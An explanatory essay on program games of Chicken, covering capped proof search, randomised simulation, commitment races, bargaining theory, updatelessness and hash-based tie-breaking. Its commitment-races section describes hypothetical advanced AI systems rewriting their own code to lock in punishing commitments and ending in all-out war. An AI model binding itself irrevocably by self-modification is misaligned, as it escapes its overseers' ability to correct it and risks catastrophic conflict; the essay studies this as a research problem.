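When searches are limited, two BoldBots crash for a different reason. The system can prove that each goes straight, but every proof is longer than k characters. When searches are unlimited, PA has no proof that either goes straight.

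How much longer than k a proof of failure must be depends on bounded consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system can't prove this for all n at once, but it can prove it for any particular n with a finite check. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that a proof of Con(n) must have at least nᶜ characters, for some fixed c above 0. To their knowledge, whether a proof of about n characters exists is still an open question.

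If the system can prove that a search of up to k characters for a proof of some short statement fails, it can derive Con(n) for an n just below k. This is because a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k characters could be extended by a few lines into a proof of any short statement, so every such search would succeed. If the proof of failure had only about k characters, it would settle the open question.

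Duclaux and colleagues give both programs in a match the same cap, but we can extend their argument to unequal caps k < K. The CarefulBot with the larger cap can win only if S has a proof of roughly Con(k) in about K characters. Whether such a proof exists when K is only slightly above k is the open question. When K is exponentially larger than k, the program with the larger cap has room for the complete check. The other program can't win in that case, because it would need a proof of roughly Con(K) in about k characters, which the lower bound rules out. The results for BoldBot follow by swapping the moves.

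| Caps | Two CarefulBots | Two BoldBots |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | both swerve | crash |
| K slightly above k | both swerve, unless a short proof of failure exists | crash, unless a short proof of failure exists |
| K exponentially above k | larger goes straight, smaller swerves | smaller goes straight, larger swerves |

Doubling a program's cap may not help its designer. If no short proof of failure exists, two BoldBots with caps of one billion and two billion crash, just as two with equal caps do. With unlimited searches, one extra axiom would make one of them swerve.

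The same gap affects games between programs with equal caps. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent's text is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot that search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot also cooperates if it can prove within its cap that the search fails, and otherwise it defects. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on questions like this one. They assume by default that no short proof of failure exists, and repeat their equilibrium analysis under the opposite assumption.

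In Chicken, short proofs of failure would lead to more swerving in DupocBot's games. With equal caps, CarefulBot always swerves against DupocBot, because the two proofs that would make CarefulBot go straight contradict each other. If DupocBot had a short proof that CarefulBot's search fails, it would swerve too, and each would get 2 instead of 3 for DupocBot and 1 for CarefulBot. Against BoldBot, DupocBot always goes straight. A short proof that DupocBot's search fails would make BoldBot swerve and prevent a crash.

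### Stopping a simulation at random

A program can also run its opponent's code instead of searching for proofs about it. Cooper and colleagues point out that this works even when the code is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network whose output may be impossible to prove anything about. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other in an endless regress.

Cooper and colleagues describe a simple solution that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With some small probability e, the program makes a default move without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and responds to the simulated move. If both programs work this way, each level of simulation has the same chance of being the last, so the process ends with probability 1. It takes (1 − e)/e simulations on average, or 9 when e = 0.1.

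Oesterheld argued that simulation takes less computation than proof search. Critch and colleagues replied that proof search could be more efficient if it began with statements that cut short the loop of each program reasoning about the other. For two FairBots, "both programs swerve" is such a statement.

Suppose both programs swerve by default and otherwise do the opposite of the simulated move. Let x be the probability that such a program goes straight. It goes straight when it runs a simulation and the simulated program swerves, so x = (1 − e)(1 − x), which gives x = (1 − e)/(2 − e). With e = 0.1, this is about 0.47. The two programs run separate simulations, so their moves are independent and they crash in about 22% of games. Each program's average payoff is 1.55.

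As e shrinks, x approaches 1/2 and the programs get closer to the randomising equilibrium of ordinary Chicken. But the two programs are not themselves in equilibrium. A designer who switches to NerveBot gets 3, because the other program swerves both by default and after every simulation.

Now suppose the programs copy the simulated move instead and still swerve by default. The innermost simulated program swerves, the next one copies it, and so on up to the real programs, so both swerve in every game and get 2. The default matters because two copying programs that go straight by default always crash.

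Switching to NerveBot doesn't pay against a copying program. NerveBot gets 3 when its opponent skips the simulation and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3e, or 0.3. But a designer can gain by going straight only occasionally. If a program goes straight with probability p, the copying program goes straight with probability (1 − e)p. Putting these into the payoff formula for independent moves gives

2 + ep − 2(1 − e)p².

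The payoff is more than 2 when p is small. It is highest at p = e/(4(1 − e)), where the gain is e²/(8(1 − e)). With e = 0.1, the best deviation is going straight about 2.8% of the time, which raises the payoff from 2 to about 2.0014. The two copying programs are therefore only approximately in equilibrium. With e = 0.01, the gain falls to about 0.00001, but the average number of simulations rises to 99.

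The gain depends on the particular payoffs. A program gains one point by going straight against a program that swerves, and loses one point by swerving against a program that goes straight. The deviator gains a point slightly more often than it loses one, because the copying program sometimes skips its simulation. Crashes also lower the deviator's score, but they are rare enough to ignore when p is small. If we swap the 1s and 0s to get the Prisoner's Dilemma, the loss becomes two points, and copying is an exact equilibrium for any e up to 1/2.

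### What simulation can sustain

A program could catch an occasional deviator by simulating its opponent twice. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a game of trust. Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program twice and sends the money only if both simulations return the $4. If player 2's program keeps everything with probability q, player 2 earns (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) on average, which is never more than the $2 from always returning the $4. With a single simulation, player 2 would earn (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average, which is more than $2 when q is small.

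This works because player 2's program doesn't need to simulate anything. In Chicken, each program has to simulate the other. If each simulation starts two more with probability 1 − e, the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues calculate that when e is below 1/2, the process ends with probability at most e/(1 − e), which is 11% when e = 0.1. The same problem arises when a program in a three-player game simulates both of its opponents.

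In their solution, each program sets the depth of its simulations in advance. It reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below e. If the count is zero, it moves at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with some numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs get lower counts, so the process has to end. A simulated program can't determine whether it is a simulation, because its input doesn't show how many numbers were removed.

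If all the programs read the same random sequence, the simulations resemble a repeated game, with each program responding to the moves made at lower counts. This lets the programs of Cooper and colleagues sustain any achievable payoffs above the minimax values when they share randomness. A program can't escape punishment by using private random numbers, because its simulation then returns a marker in place of a move, and the other programs can respond to the marker with punishment.

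For Chicken, suppose each program goes straight if it has seen the other go straight or return the marker at a lower count, and otherwise swerves. A deviator that always goes straight gets 3 if the count is zero, which happens with probability e. At any higher count, its opponent has seen it go straight and does the same, so they crash and the deviator gets 0. If it instead swerves at the higher counts, it gets 1 there, for an overall average of 1 + 2e. This is no better than the 2 it would get from mutual swerving when e is at most 1/2, and the same calculation covers deviations that start at a higher count. Shared randomness therefore makes mutual swerving an exact equilibrium.

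The programs need to store their simulation results. Cooper and colleagues show that, when e is small, the expected running time is infinite if the programs repeat identical simulations. If they look up earlier results instead, the expected time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/e, provided their rules for responding are quick to compute.

Without a shared sequence, a program can make a deviation hard to detect by basing its move on a random number that stays the same across all of one player's simulations. That player then sees it go straight in every simulation or in none. If the program goes straight with probability q, the player detects the deviation with probability at most q, independently of whether the real program goes straight.

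Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind can still sustain every payoff that is strictly above the minimax values and reachable by independent randomising, if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma with our swapped payoffs meets this condition, because defecting always adds one point for the defector and takes two from the other player. Chicken doesn't, because the harm from a crash depends on both moves together.

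Cooper and colleagues also prove a limit for all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it. In their example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10, but a pirate who defects alone gets 14. When several defect, only the two lowest-numbered defectors get 14, so pirates 1 and 2 lose nothing if the others defect in return. The other two can deter either of them only by both hiring a lawyer, who then enforces equal shares of 9. Without shared randomness, those two notice the defection independently and often fail to act together. As a result, no programs of this type can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, although each pirate's minimax value is at most 9.

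The proof assigns each program a depth, the largest number of nested simulations it starts in a given run. A program can deviate only in runs where its depth is at least t, and its opponent can detect the deviation only in runs where the opponent's depth is at least t + 1.

This applies to mutual swerving in Chicken. Let a be the probability that the deviator's depth is at least t, and b the probability that the opponent's depth is at least t + 1. If the deviator goes straight when its depth is at least t, it gets at least 2 + a − b − 2ab. This is unprofitable only if b is at least a/(1 + 2a). Every program has a depth of at least 0, so each program must reach depth 1 with probability at least 1/3. Repeating the step gives at least 1/5 for depth 2, 1/7 for depth 3, and so on.

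The expected depth is the sum of these probabilities, and 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … grows without limit. Without shared randomness, simulating programs could sustain exact mutual swerving only if their expected depth were infinite. A program that stops with a fixed probability at each level has a finite expected depth, so some deviation always yields a higher payoff against it, though the gain may be small. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which equilibria simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

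## Committing before learning, and how races arise

A program with a capped search stops when it reaches the cap. In Chicken, an agent may also do well to stop on purpose and commit to a move before it learns anything about its opponent's move.

### When finding out does harm

Learning a move that is already settled never lowers your expected payoff. Suppose the opponent goes straight with probability b, whatever you do. If you learn its move first, you do the opposite and get 3(1 − b) + b = 3 − 2b on average. If you don't, you get at most the larger of 3(1 − b), from going straight, and 2 − b, from swerving. Learning therefore adds b to your expected payoff when b is below 1/2, and 1 − b when it is above.

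Learning the opponent's move can hurt you when that move depends on whether you will learn it. For example, a person playing against an omniscient being goes straight because the being will foresee this and swerve. If the opponent can read your policy, you can reverse the advantage by committing to go straight, but you have to do so before you learn the opponent's move. Once you know that the opponent is committed to going straight, committing to go straight too only causes a crash.

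A best-responder that understands this may prefer to stop being one. Suppose it faces NerveBot with probability p, and otherwise a predictor that reads its policy and plays the best move against it. If it binds itself to go straight, it averages 3(1 − p). If it stays a best-responder, both kinds of opponent go straight, so it swerves and gets 1. Binding gives a higher average whenever p is below 2/3, so an agent can do better by binding itself even when it thinks it is probably facing NerveBot, as long as it does so before it checks which opponent it has.

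### Logical time

Abram Demski's *Logical Time* (2018) offers a vocabulary for this. A chess player considering a bishop move plays out the game in her head, sees that she loses, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game never happens, but her real move depends on how it ended. In Demski's terms, the real game is later than the imagined one in logical time. An agent that tries to predict something is trying to be later than it, and two agents that predict each other are competing to be the later one. Demski notes that in games like Chicken, you in a sense want to be earlier.

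The logical order described so far is a relation between two finished programs. Logical time also applies to an agent that is still thinking, because each further step can add to what its choice depends on.

Demski then treats every game as a repeated one. An agent predicts how a game will go by looking at similar games that are small enough to work out, including the same game with both players given less time to think. It can respond to those versions as it would to earlier rounds of a repeated game. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, it can play tit-for-tat by cooperating if the opponent cooperated in the version with less time to think.

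Suppose both players in Chicken start by swerving, and at each further step of thought play the best reply to the other's previous move. Both go straight at step 1, both swerve at step 2, and so on, so the result depends on when they stop. If one player goes straight at every step, the other swerves at every step and the stubborn player gets 3. Two stubborn players crash at every step. Drawing on work about learning in groups of agents, Demski calls adapting to the other player "learning" and stubbornly going straight "teaching". A player generally has reason to do both, but Demski finds it hard to say what it would mean to pursue both aims at once.

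The tables of moves rank by rank have the same structure, since a program's move at each rank depends only on lower ranks. But Demski warns against taking the idea too seriously, and his toy model shows why. If a theorem prover lists theorems in order of proof length, we can treat a theorem's place on the list as its time. A stronger proof system finds shorter proofs, however, so an agent can reach a later time either by searching longer or by adding axioms. When an agent searches longer but its predictor has stronger axioms, the agent wrongly concludes that it can't influence the prediction (a form of the "agent simulates predictor" problem). Logical inductors reduce the two measures to roughly one, because they eventually learn to predict what stronger systems prove.

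A commenter pointed out that the two agents may imagine different earlier rounds, a difficulty that matters more for Chicken. Each agent may then see itself as the stubborn player whom the other has already learned to avoid.

### The commitment races problem

Daniel Kokotajlo described where this can lead in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He uses "consequentialists" more narrowly than usual, to mean agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It is also a coward, because it gives in to credible threats unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.

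When two of these agents meet, each knows that the other will adapt to any commitment it learns of, so each gains by having a commitment in place for the other to discover. As with programs, being first has little to do with clock time. Each agent learns about the other along its own timeline and gives way to whatever commitments it has learned of so far. More thought would help an agent choose a wiser commitment, but it might also reveal the other's commitment, and the agent would then give way instead of making its own. So each agent commits earlier, and knowing less, than would otherwise be sensible.

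Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game with the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. Both gain from letting it grow, but each wants to end the game one turn before the other does.

Agents that commit without knowing each other's commitments may end up with incompatible ones, as when two drivers both throw out their steering wheels. Kokotajlo gives another example, in which neither side sets out to take advantage of the other. Two advanced AI systems think for a while about game theory, and each rewrites itself to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the limit. When they meet many years later, their policies lock them into all-out war.

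Both solutions are standard definitions of a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two players' gains over no agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In symmetric Chicken, both solutions give each player 2. But suppose two players are dividing 90 hours of computer time, each values the hours it uses, and player 1 can use at most 45. If they don't agree, neither gets any.

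| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 45 | 45 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 30 | 60 |

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the players' hours, which here gives player 1 the most it can use, 45 hours. The other definition gives each player two-thirds of its maximum, or 30 hours for player 1 and 60 for player 2. If player 1 has bound itself to the Nash solution and player 2 to the other, they demand 105 hours in total when only 90 are available. Both players consider their own demands fair, but they are bound to punish each other for them.

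A reader objected that a commitment does nothing unless the other side sees it, so a driver who wears a blindfold won't be swayed when the other throws out the steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is also a kind of commitment, because the driver must then act on prior beliefs whatever the other driver does. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash if each expects the other to be watching.

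In the post, Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that software can bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its code, and can more easily prove that it has done so. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputation. He doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, or that he is certain the problem is big. But he recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and later being glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

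### Choosing when to commit

Economists met the same problem in markets with two firms. When each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, a firm that commits to a large output first makes the other cut back. Economists call the one that commits first the Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such markets in 1934. Both firms want to lead, and Stackelberg concluded that economists couldn't in general use theory to predict which of them would.

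*Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (Hamilton and Slutsky 1988, published as an article in 1990) lets two firms choose when to move. There are two periods, and each firm sets its output in one of them. A firm that waits until the second period sees any output the other set in the first. In two equilibria, one firm leads and the other follows. In a third, both commit in the first period to the outputs they would have chosen in an ordinary simultaneous game. This equilibrium is fragile because waiting is never worse for either firm than committing to that output, and is sometimes better.

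The decision whether to commit is a game of Chicken. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) gives formulas for the profits in a simple version of this market. If the two firms are identical and the market size is chosen to give whole numbers, the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. If both wait, they earn 16 each, and if both commit to the leader's output, they earn nothing.

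We can add the same two periods to Chicken itself. In the first period, each player either commits to going straight or waits. If both wait, they play the randomising equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, which is worth 1.5 to each.

| | Other commits | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Wait** | 1, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is another game of Chicken, with a worse payoff for mutual restraint. If the players behave alike, each commits with probability 0.6. Both commit 36% of the time and crash. Both wait 16% of the time, and a quarter of those games also end in a crash. The option to commit early therefore raises the crash rate from 25% to 40% and lowers each player's average payoff from 1.5 to 1.2.

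In *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*, van Damme and Hurkens (1993) ask which equilibria of an ordinary game survive when the players choose when to move. An equilibrium in which players randomise survives only if neither player could gain by moving first, which rules out the one in Chicken. Equilibria in which each player makes a fixed move all survive in a weak sense, but many fail a stricter test they propose.

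Suppose both players in Chicken are sure that if neither commits in the first period, player 1 will go straight and player 2 will swerve in the second. Player 1 then has no reason to commit, since waiting leads to the same payoff of 3 and avoids a crash if player 2 commits. This shared certainty therefore lets player 2 win, because player 2 can commit to going straight while player 1 waits, and player 1 then has to swerve.

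In the 1996 paper, van Damme and Hurkens look for a way to choose between the two possible leaders when one firm has lower costs. They use risk dominance, a criterion that favours the equilibrium players would find safer if they didn't know which one to expect. In a two-by-two game, it selects the equilibrium where the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is larger. For one pair of unequal firms, with the market scaled as before, their formulas give these profits:

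| | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leads while the other follows | 32 | 12.5 |
| Both wait | 28.4 | 11.1 |
| Follows while the other leads | 20.25 | 4 |
| Both commit | 8 | −5 |

When the low-cost firm leads, it would lose about 3.6 by waiting, and the high-cost firm would lose 9 by committing too, so the product of these losses is 32. When the high-cost firm leads, the product is only about 17. The low-cost firm gains more from committing and risks less if both commit, so it leads. Van Damme and Hurkens show that the same holds in the full game, where firms can commit to any output.

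In our Chicken table the two products are equal, so risk dominance doesn't select either equilibrium. If one player had less to lose from a crash, and both players knew which one, risk dominance would favour that player.

People don't behave as the theory predicts. In experiments with a version of Hamilton and Slutsky's game, it was extremely rare for one firm to lead and the other to follow. Often both produced the amounts expected when firms move simultaneously. Followers also learned to punish leaders who exploited them and to reward those who held back. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, explain part of this by assuming that players think different numbers of steps ahead. For realistic numbers of steps, their model rules out the leader–follower equilibria, and a firm that moves first commits to producing less than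 a Stackelberg leader would.

### Trying to commit at the same time

Other economists assume that both sides try to commit before bargaining, and that an attempt may fail. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models two players who make demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each player learns how much it would lose itself, then decides whether to give way. Each may have hoped that it would lose a lot by backing down and that the other would lose little. If both would lose a lot, they may fail to agree even though each has acted rationally throughout.

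Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker result in 2008, in a model where each attempt to commit slightly lowers a player's payoff. If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain after each player rules out strategies that are always worse than some other. In two of them one player takes everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If an attempt succeeds only with probability q below 1, a single outcome remains, in which the players end up in conflict with probability q², or 81% of the time when q = 0.9. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the lesson is that incompatible attempts may be unavoidable when players can make them only before negotiations and can't be sure of success.

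Unreliable commitments cause more certain trouble than reliable ones. If the other player is certain to be committed to taking everything, a counter-commitment wins nothing and loses a little, so it is better not to try. If the other player's attempt to commit may fail, a counter-commitment has some chance of taking everything, and since a player who yields gets nothing anyway, there is little to lose by trying.

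In Chicken, yielding has a payoff of 1, which weakens the pressure to commit. Suppose each player can try to commit to going straight without penalty, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. A player whose attempt fails yields to a committed opponent, and if both attempts fail, the players randomise as before.

| | Other tries | Other doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| **Try** | 1.375 | 2.25 |
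| **Don't try** | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The entries are the row player's average payoffs. Trying is better whatever the other does, so both try and get 1.375, although both would get 1.5 if neither tried. With this payoff table, trying is better whatever the other does when the success rate is below 0.6, but it leaves both players worse off only if the rate is also above 0.4. Above 0.6, a player who expects the other to try does better by holding back, so the players again face the problem of who leads.

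### Would capable agents race at all?

In all these models, a player who learns of a commitment gives way to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented timeless decision theory, thinks giving way is the mistake. In his view, commitment races occur only between agents that act like idiots when someone presents them with a commitment. He would refuse an unfair demand just often enough that his opponent gained no more from it than from a fair one. Committing earlier wouldn't help the opponent, because Yudkowsky's answer doesn't depend on who committed first.

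Kokotajlo largely agreed that agents that deserve to be called "rational" would handle such cases well. By his definition, an agent that refuses in this way isn't a consequentialist, because it accepts a worse outcome in the case at hand. He was less sure that the AI systems people build would handle these cases well. Experts asked to explain rationality tend to offer theories that recommend best-responding, and an immature system might also learn to best-respond and commit itself before it learned better.

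Kokotajlo also saw grounds for optimism, because most agents, like people, start with some resistance to exploitation, and the more such agents there are, the less bullying works. In Chicken, suppose a fraction s of opponents behave like FairBot, swerving with those who swerve and going straight against NerveBot. The rest go straight against anyone who swerves and swerve against anyone who goes straight. SwerveBot then averages 2s + (1 − s), or 1 + s, and NerveBot averages 3(1 − s), so NerveBot does better than SwerveBot only when s is below 1/2.

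Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doubts that anyone has a general solution. He said he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others seemed stuck in the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a decision theory, even informally. Dai also thought it plausible that there is no neat answer, and that clever agents would simply try to win the races, or mix racing with trading. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either. He had meant to describe properties that a solution would need, and these rule out some naive proposals.

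Another participant pointed out that the other side can use Yudkowsky's argument too. Suppose you hold that both drivers should swerve, and you punish anyone who goes straight against you. Your opponent holds that it has the right of way, and punishes anyone who won't accept that. Each policy is meant to give the other side a reason to adapt, and works only if the other side does. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents would play in a way that gives neither a reason to try to be one step more sophisticated than the other. His critic replied that this too is a standard of fair play, and that agents that started from different beliefs might not share it.

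Accidents can happen even when both players understand the rules. Derek Parfit imagined one in 1984. You share a desert island with a man who has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He forces you to work for him by threatening to set it off. You then make yourself into someone who always ignores threats, and he stops threatening you because he can see that you have changed. One day he forgets this and threatens you again, demanding the coconut you have just picked. You ignore him and he blows up the island. Parfit thought it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, because the risk was small compared with the benefit, but irrational to ignore that last threat.

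### What updatelessness leaves open

An updateless agent seems well equipped for these situations, since it follows the policy that looked best before it learned what its opponent was doing. The standard example is a bet called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying gains you nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

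Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this doesn't solve the problem of commitment races but moves it into the prior, the beliefs from which the agent chose its policy. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond well to what it finds, but anyone who can influence or foresee that information also gains leverage over the agent. The agent must therefore decide which information to act on. If it uses everything it knows to decide, the information has already influenced it, and if it uses less, it is relying on its prior.

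As with policy selection, two updateless agents that each expect the other to yield will both go straight and crash, even though each chose the best policy by its own prior. With different priors, one might have yielded, but updateless decision theory doesn't specify the priors.

Yudkowsky objected to the picture of an agent that is afraid to learn. He said an updateless agent can learn anything, because it reacts to each piece of information the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had caricatured the idea for lay readers. He meant that the past self had to decide how to react before it knew much, and that different past selves would decide differently.

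Someone suggested drawing the line elsewhere, so that an agent ignores its observations when choosing its policy but always acts on what it works out by thinking. Thinking would then never put it at a disadvantage. Soto doubted that observation and thinking can be sharply separated, and saw no guarantee that other agents would respect the distinction if they could gain by exploiting an agent that did. In a game between programs, such an agent would also be back in the position of the better predictor, because it predicts its opponent by thinking about the opponent's code.

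Soto also questioned whether greater intelligence would make coordination easy. As a system improves at Go, it finds it easier to beat a human but not to beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. He thought bargaining might be more like playing a copy, since smarter agents find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. He put the chance that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily at under 50%. This estimate is a judgement, and neither he nor his opponents have derived their conclusions.

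### Policies that can change

A prior does the most damage when it leaves out a possibility. An agent that has never thought of NerveBot can't give it any probability, so it may commit to going straight on the assumption that every opponent will yield. Open-minded updatelessness, proposed in 2023, is meant for this case. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have held at the start had it known of that possibility, then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

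The proposal's example is a game of Chicken in which the opponent moves first. The agent knows only of predictors that swerve when they foresee that it will go straight, so it expects to see its opponent swerve. The opponent goes straight instead, and the agent realises only then that some opponents always do.

An agent that keeps to its original policy crashes, while one that simply responds to what it sees swerves, which any predictor can exploit. The open-minded agent instead estimates the probability it should have given NerveBot at the start. With our payoffs, it swerves if that probability is above 2/3. Otherwise it goes straight, even though the opponent is already doing so, because that policy would have made most opponents yield. The threshold is lower when a crash is worse. In the researchers' version, where a crash is ten times as bad as yielding, it is 1/10.

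One commenter objected that any means of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value. A predictor that foresees the agent will reconsider and swerve goes straight, so the agent gets 1 instead of the 3 a fixed policy would have earned. The researchers accept this and show that no policy can, in general, be both best under the fuller prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the policy that is best under the fuller prior because an agent aware of everything from the start would have chosen it too.

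Kokotajlo suspected that the race would start again. If strange behaviour makes others revise their priors, agents have a reason to behave strangely, and to do it early. The researchers answered that this only gives others a reason to make the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know anyway. Kokotajlo conceded that it is probably harder to change what an agent thinks it should have believed than what it believes now. The example partly supports this. A predictor that goes straight always gets its way against an ordinary best-responder, but it gets its way against the open-minded agent only if that agent concludes that it should have expected mostly NerveBots.

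Economic models suggest that a commitment can matter even if it isn't fully binding. Caruana and Einav let players change their minds as often as they like, but each change lowers their payoff. In games with two players and two moves each, there is a single equilibrium, and it doesn't depend on who moves first. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, players try to commit before negotiating, but their commitments may well fail to bind them later. As both sides' power to commit shrinks toward zero, the outcome approaches a version of the Nash bargaining solution that allows for unequal bargaining strength.

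Commitments that lapse after a while are less benign. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), both sides begin with incompatible commitments and wait until one commitment lapses. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the final terms. Bargainers in that model can still reach a deal after a clash, but two programs that have both returned "straight" have already crashed.

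## Agreeing on who yields

When two programs crash, either designer would have done better with a program that yielded. Any rule that picks one program to yield would prevent the crash, as long as both programs follow it.

### Comparing source codes

Both programs can read both texts, so the rule can depend on them. In an online discussion of the program version of Chicken, a commenter proposed comparing hashes. A hash function turns a text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one character changes the number unpredictably. Each program hashes its own code and its opponent's. The program with the higher hash goes straight if the sum of the two hashes is odd, and the program with the lower hash goes straight if the sum is even. The other program swerves.

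Both programs do the same arithmetic, so they reach the same result. One gets 3 and the other 1, and if each is equally likely to win, both designers average 2. Like a coin toss over who swerves, the rule needs no threat of punishment, because a designer who submits NerveBot instead averages only 1.5, getting 3 half the time and 0 the other half.

Two exact copies have the same hash, so comparing hashes can't decide which of them yields. The commenter suggested falling back on the players' numbers or a coin flip, and putting a random comment in each program so that exact copies rarely meet. Identical programs could also both yield. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) assumes that players in the same position choose the same probability of yielding, and asks which probability is best for both. In Chicken, always yielding is best as long as two players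 who both yield earn at least as much in total as a pair in which only one yields. The payoffs used here just meet this condition, since 2 + 2 = 3 + 1.

The rule fails if the programs use different comparisons. The commenter gave the example of a program that looks up a digit of π at a position given by the two hashes. The two programs would then pick a winner independently, so they would crash in 25% of games and average 1.5 each, as in the randomising equilibrium.

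Designers who can't talk beforehand have to guess which comparison the other will use. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) studies a similar problem, in which separately trained agents have to work together without agreed conventions. Its solution is a tie-breaking function that ranks otherwise equally good policies, so that every trainer can pick the top one. The function has to give the same ranking however each trainer has labelled the players and moves. If everyone uses this method, the result is the best equilibrium in which all trainers behave alike. In Chicken, a shared tie-breaking function could select which comparison to use, but it couldn't select the winner, because "player 1 goes straight" and "player 2 goes straight" are the same outcome when labels don't count.

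Animals in a hawk–dove contest can use who arrived first to decide who yields. The owner of a territory fights for it and an intruder retreats, which biologists call the bourgeois strategy. With the payoffs used here, two animals that follow it average 2 if each is the owner half the time. An animal that always fights or always retreats averages 1.5 against them, so neither strategy can spread. If the animals have no such difference to go by, only the randomising strategy resists invasion in this way, as *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* notes.

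The opposite convention, in which the intruder wins, would be just as stable with these payoffs. Ownership works because both animals can see which one is the owner. It is also hard to fake, since an animal can become the owner only by getting there first, whereas a program's hash is much easier to change.

### Searching for code that wins

Suppose the rule were that the program with the higher hash goes straight. A designer could then write the program once, try many different comments, and submit the version with the highest hash. If one designer tries N comments and the other tries M, the first wins with probability N/(N + M). With 99 tries against one, that is 99%, so the first designer averages 2.98 and the second 1.02. The rule therefore favors the designer with more computing power, and two designers with equal computing power still have even odds after all the extra computation.

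The commenter's odd-or-even step prevents this kind of search. If one program's hash is fixed and the other's is random, the random hash is about equally likely to be odd or even, whatever its size, so the sum is about equally likely to favour the higher or the lower number. The first program therefore wins about half the time, and no choice of comment improves its chances.

This protection disappears if one designer sees the other's finished program before submitting their own. That designer can try different comments in their program, each with a 50% chance of winning, and needs two tries on average. The advantage therefore goes to whoever submits last, rather than first as is usual in Chicken.

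The remedy is for each side to fix a number before seeing the other's. Kalai and colleagues describe a jointly controlled lottery that adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part, and a simpler version that people could write into a contract. In the simpler version, each player puts a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, player 1 insists and player 2 yields, and if they differ, the roles are reversed. By picking 1 or 2 with equal chances, either player can guarantee an even chance of insisting while the other yields, without having to trust the other to pick randomly.

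The envelopes can be mathematical. Each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract compares how many prime factors the two numbers have. Under current cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can feasibly tell whether a published number has two prime factors or three. The player who built it can open the envelope by revealing the factors. A player who sees that it has lost might refuse to reveal its factors, so the contract should count failure to reveal them as a loss.

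Another commenter in the same discussion built the lottery into CliqueBots. Each designer tosses a coin to decide whether to submit version 0 or version 1. If the versions match, one player's program goes straight, and if they differ, the other player's does. Both versions go straight against a program outside the clique. Neither designer can improve the odds by choosing a version. However, both designers must have chosen the same clique, and each program has to know which player it represents.

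### A trusted signal

Instead of building a lottery from their own numbers, the players could follow a signal from outside, such as a traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other. A correlated equilibrium is a way of sending such signals so that each player does best by following its own signal if the other player does the same. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used a game of Chicken with these payoffs:

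| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

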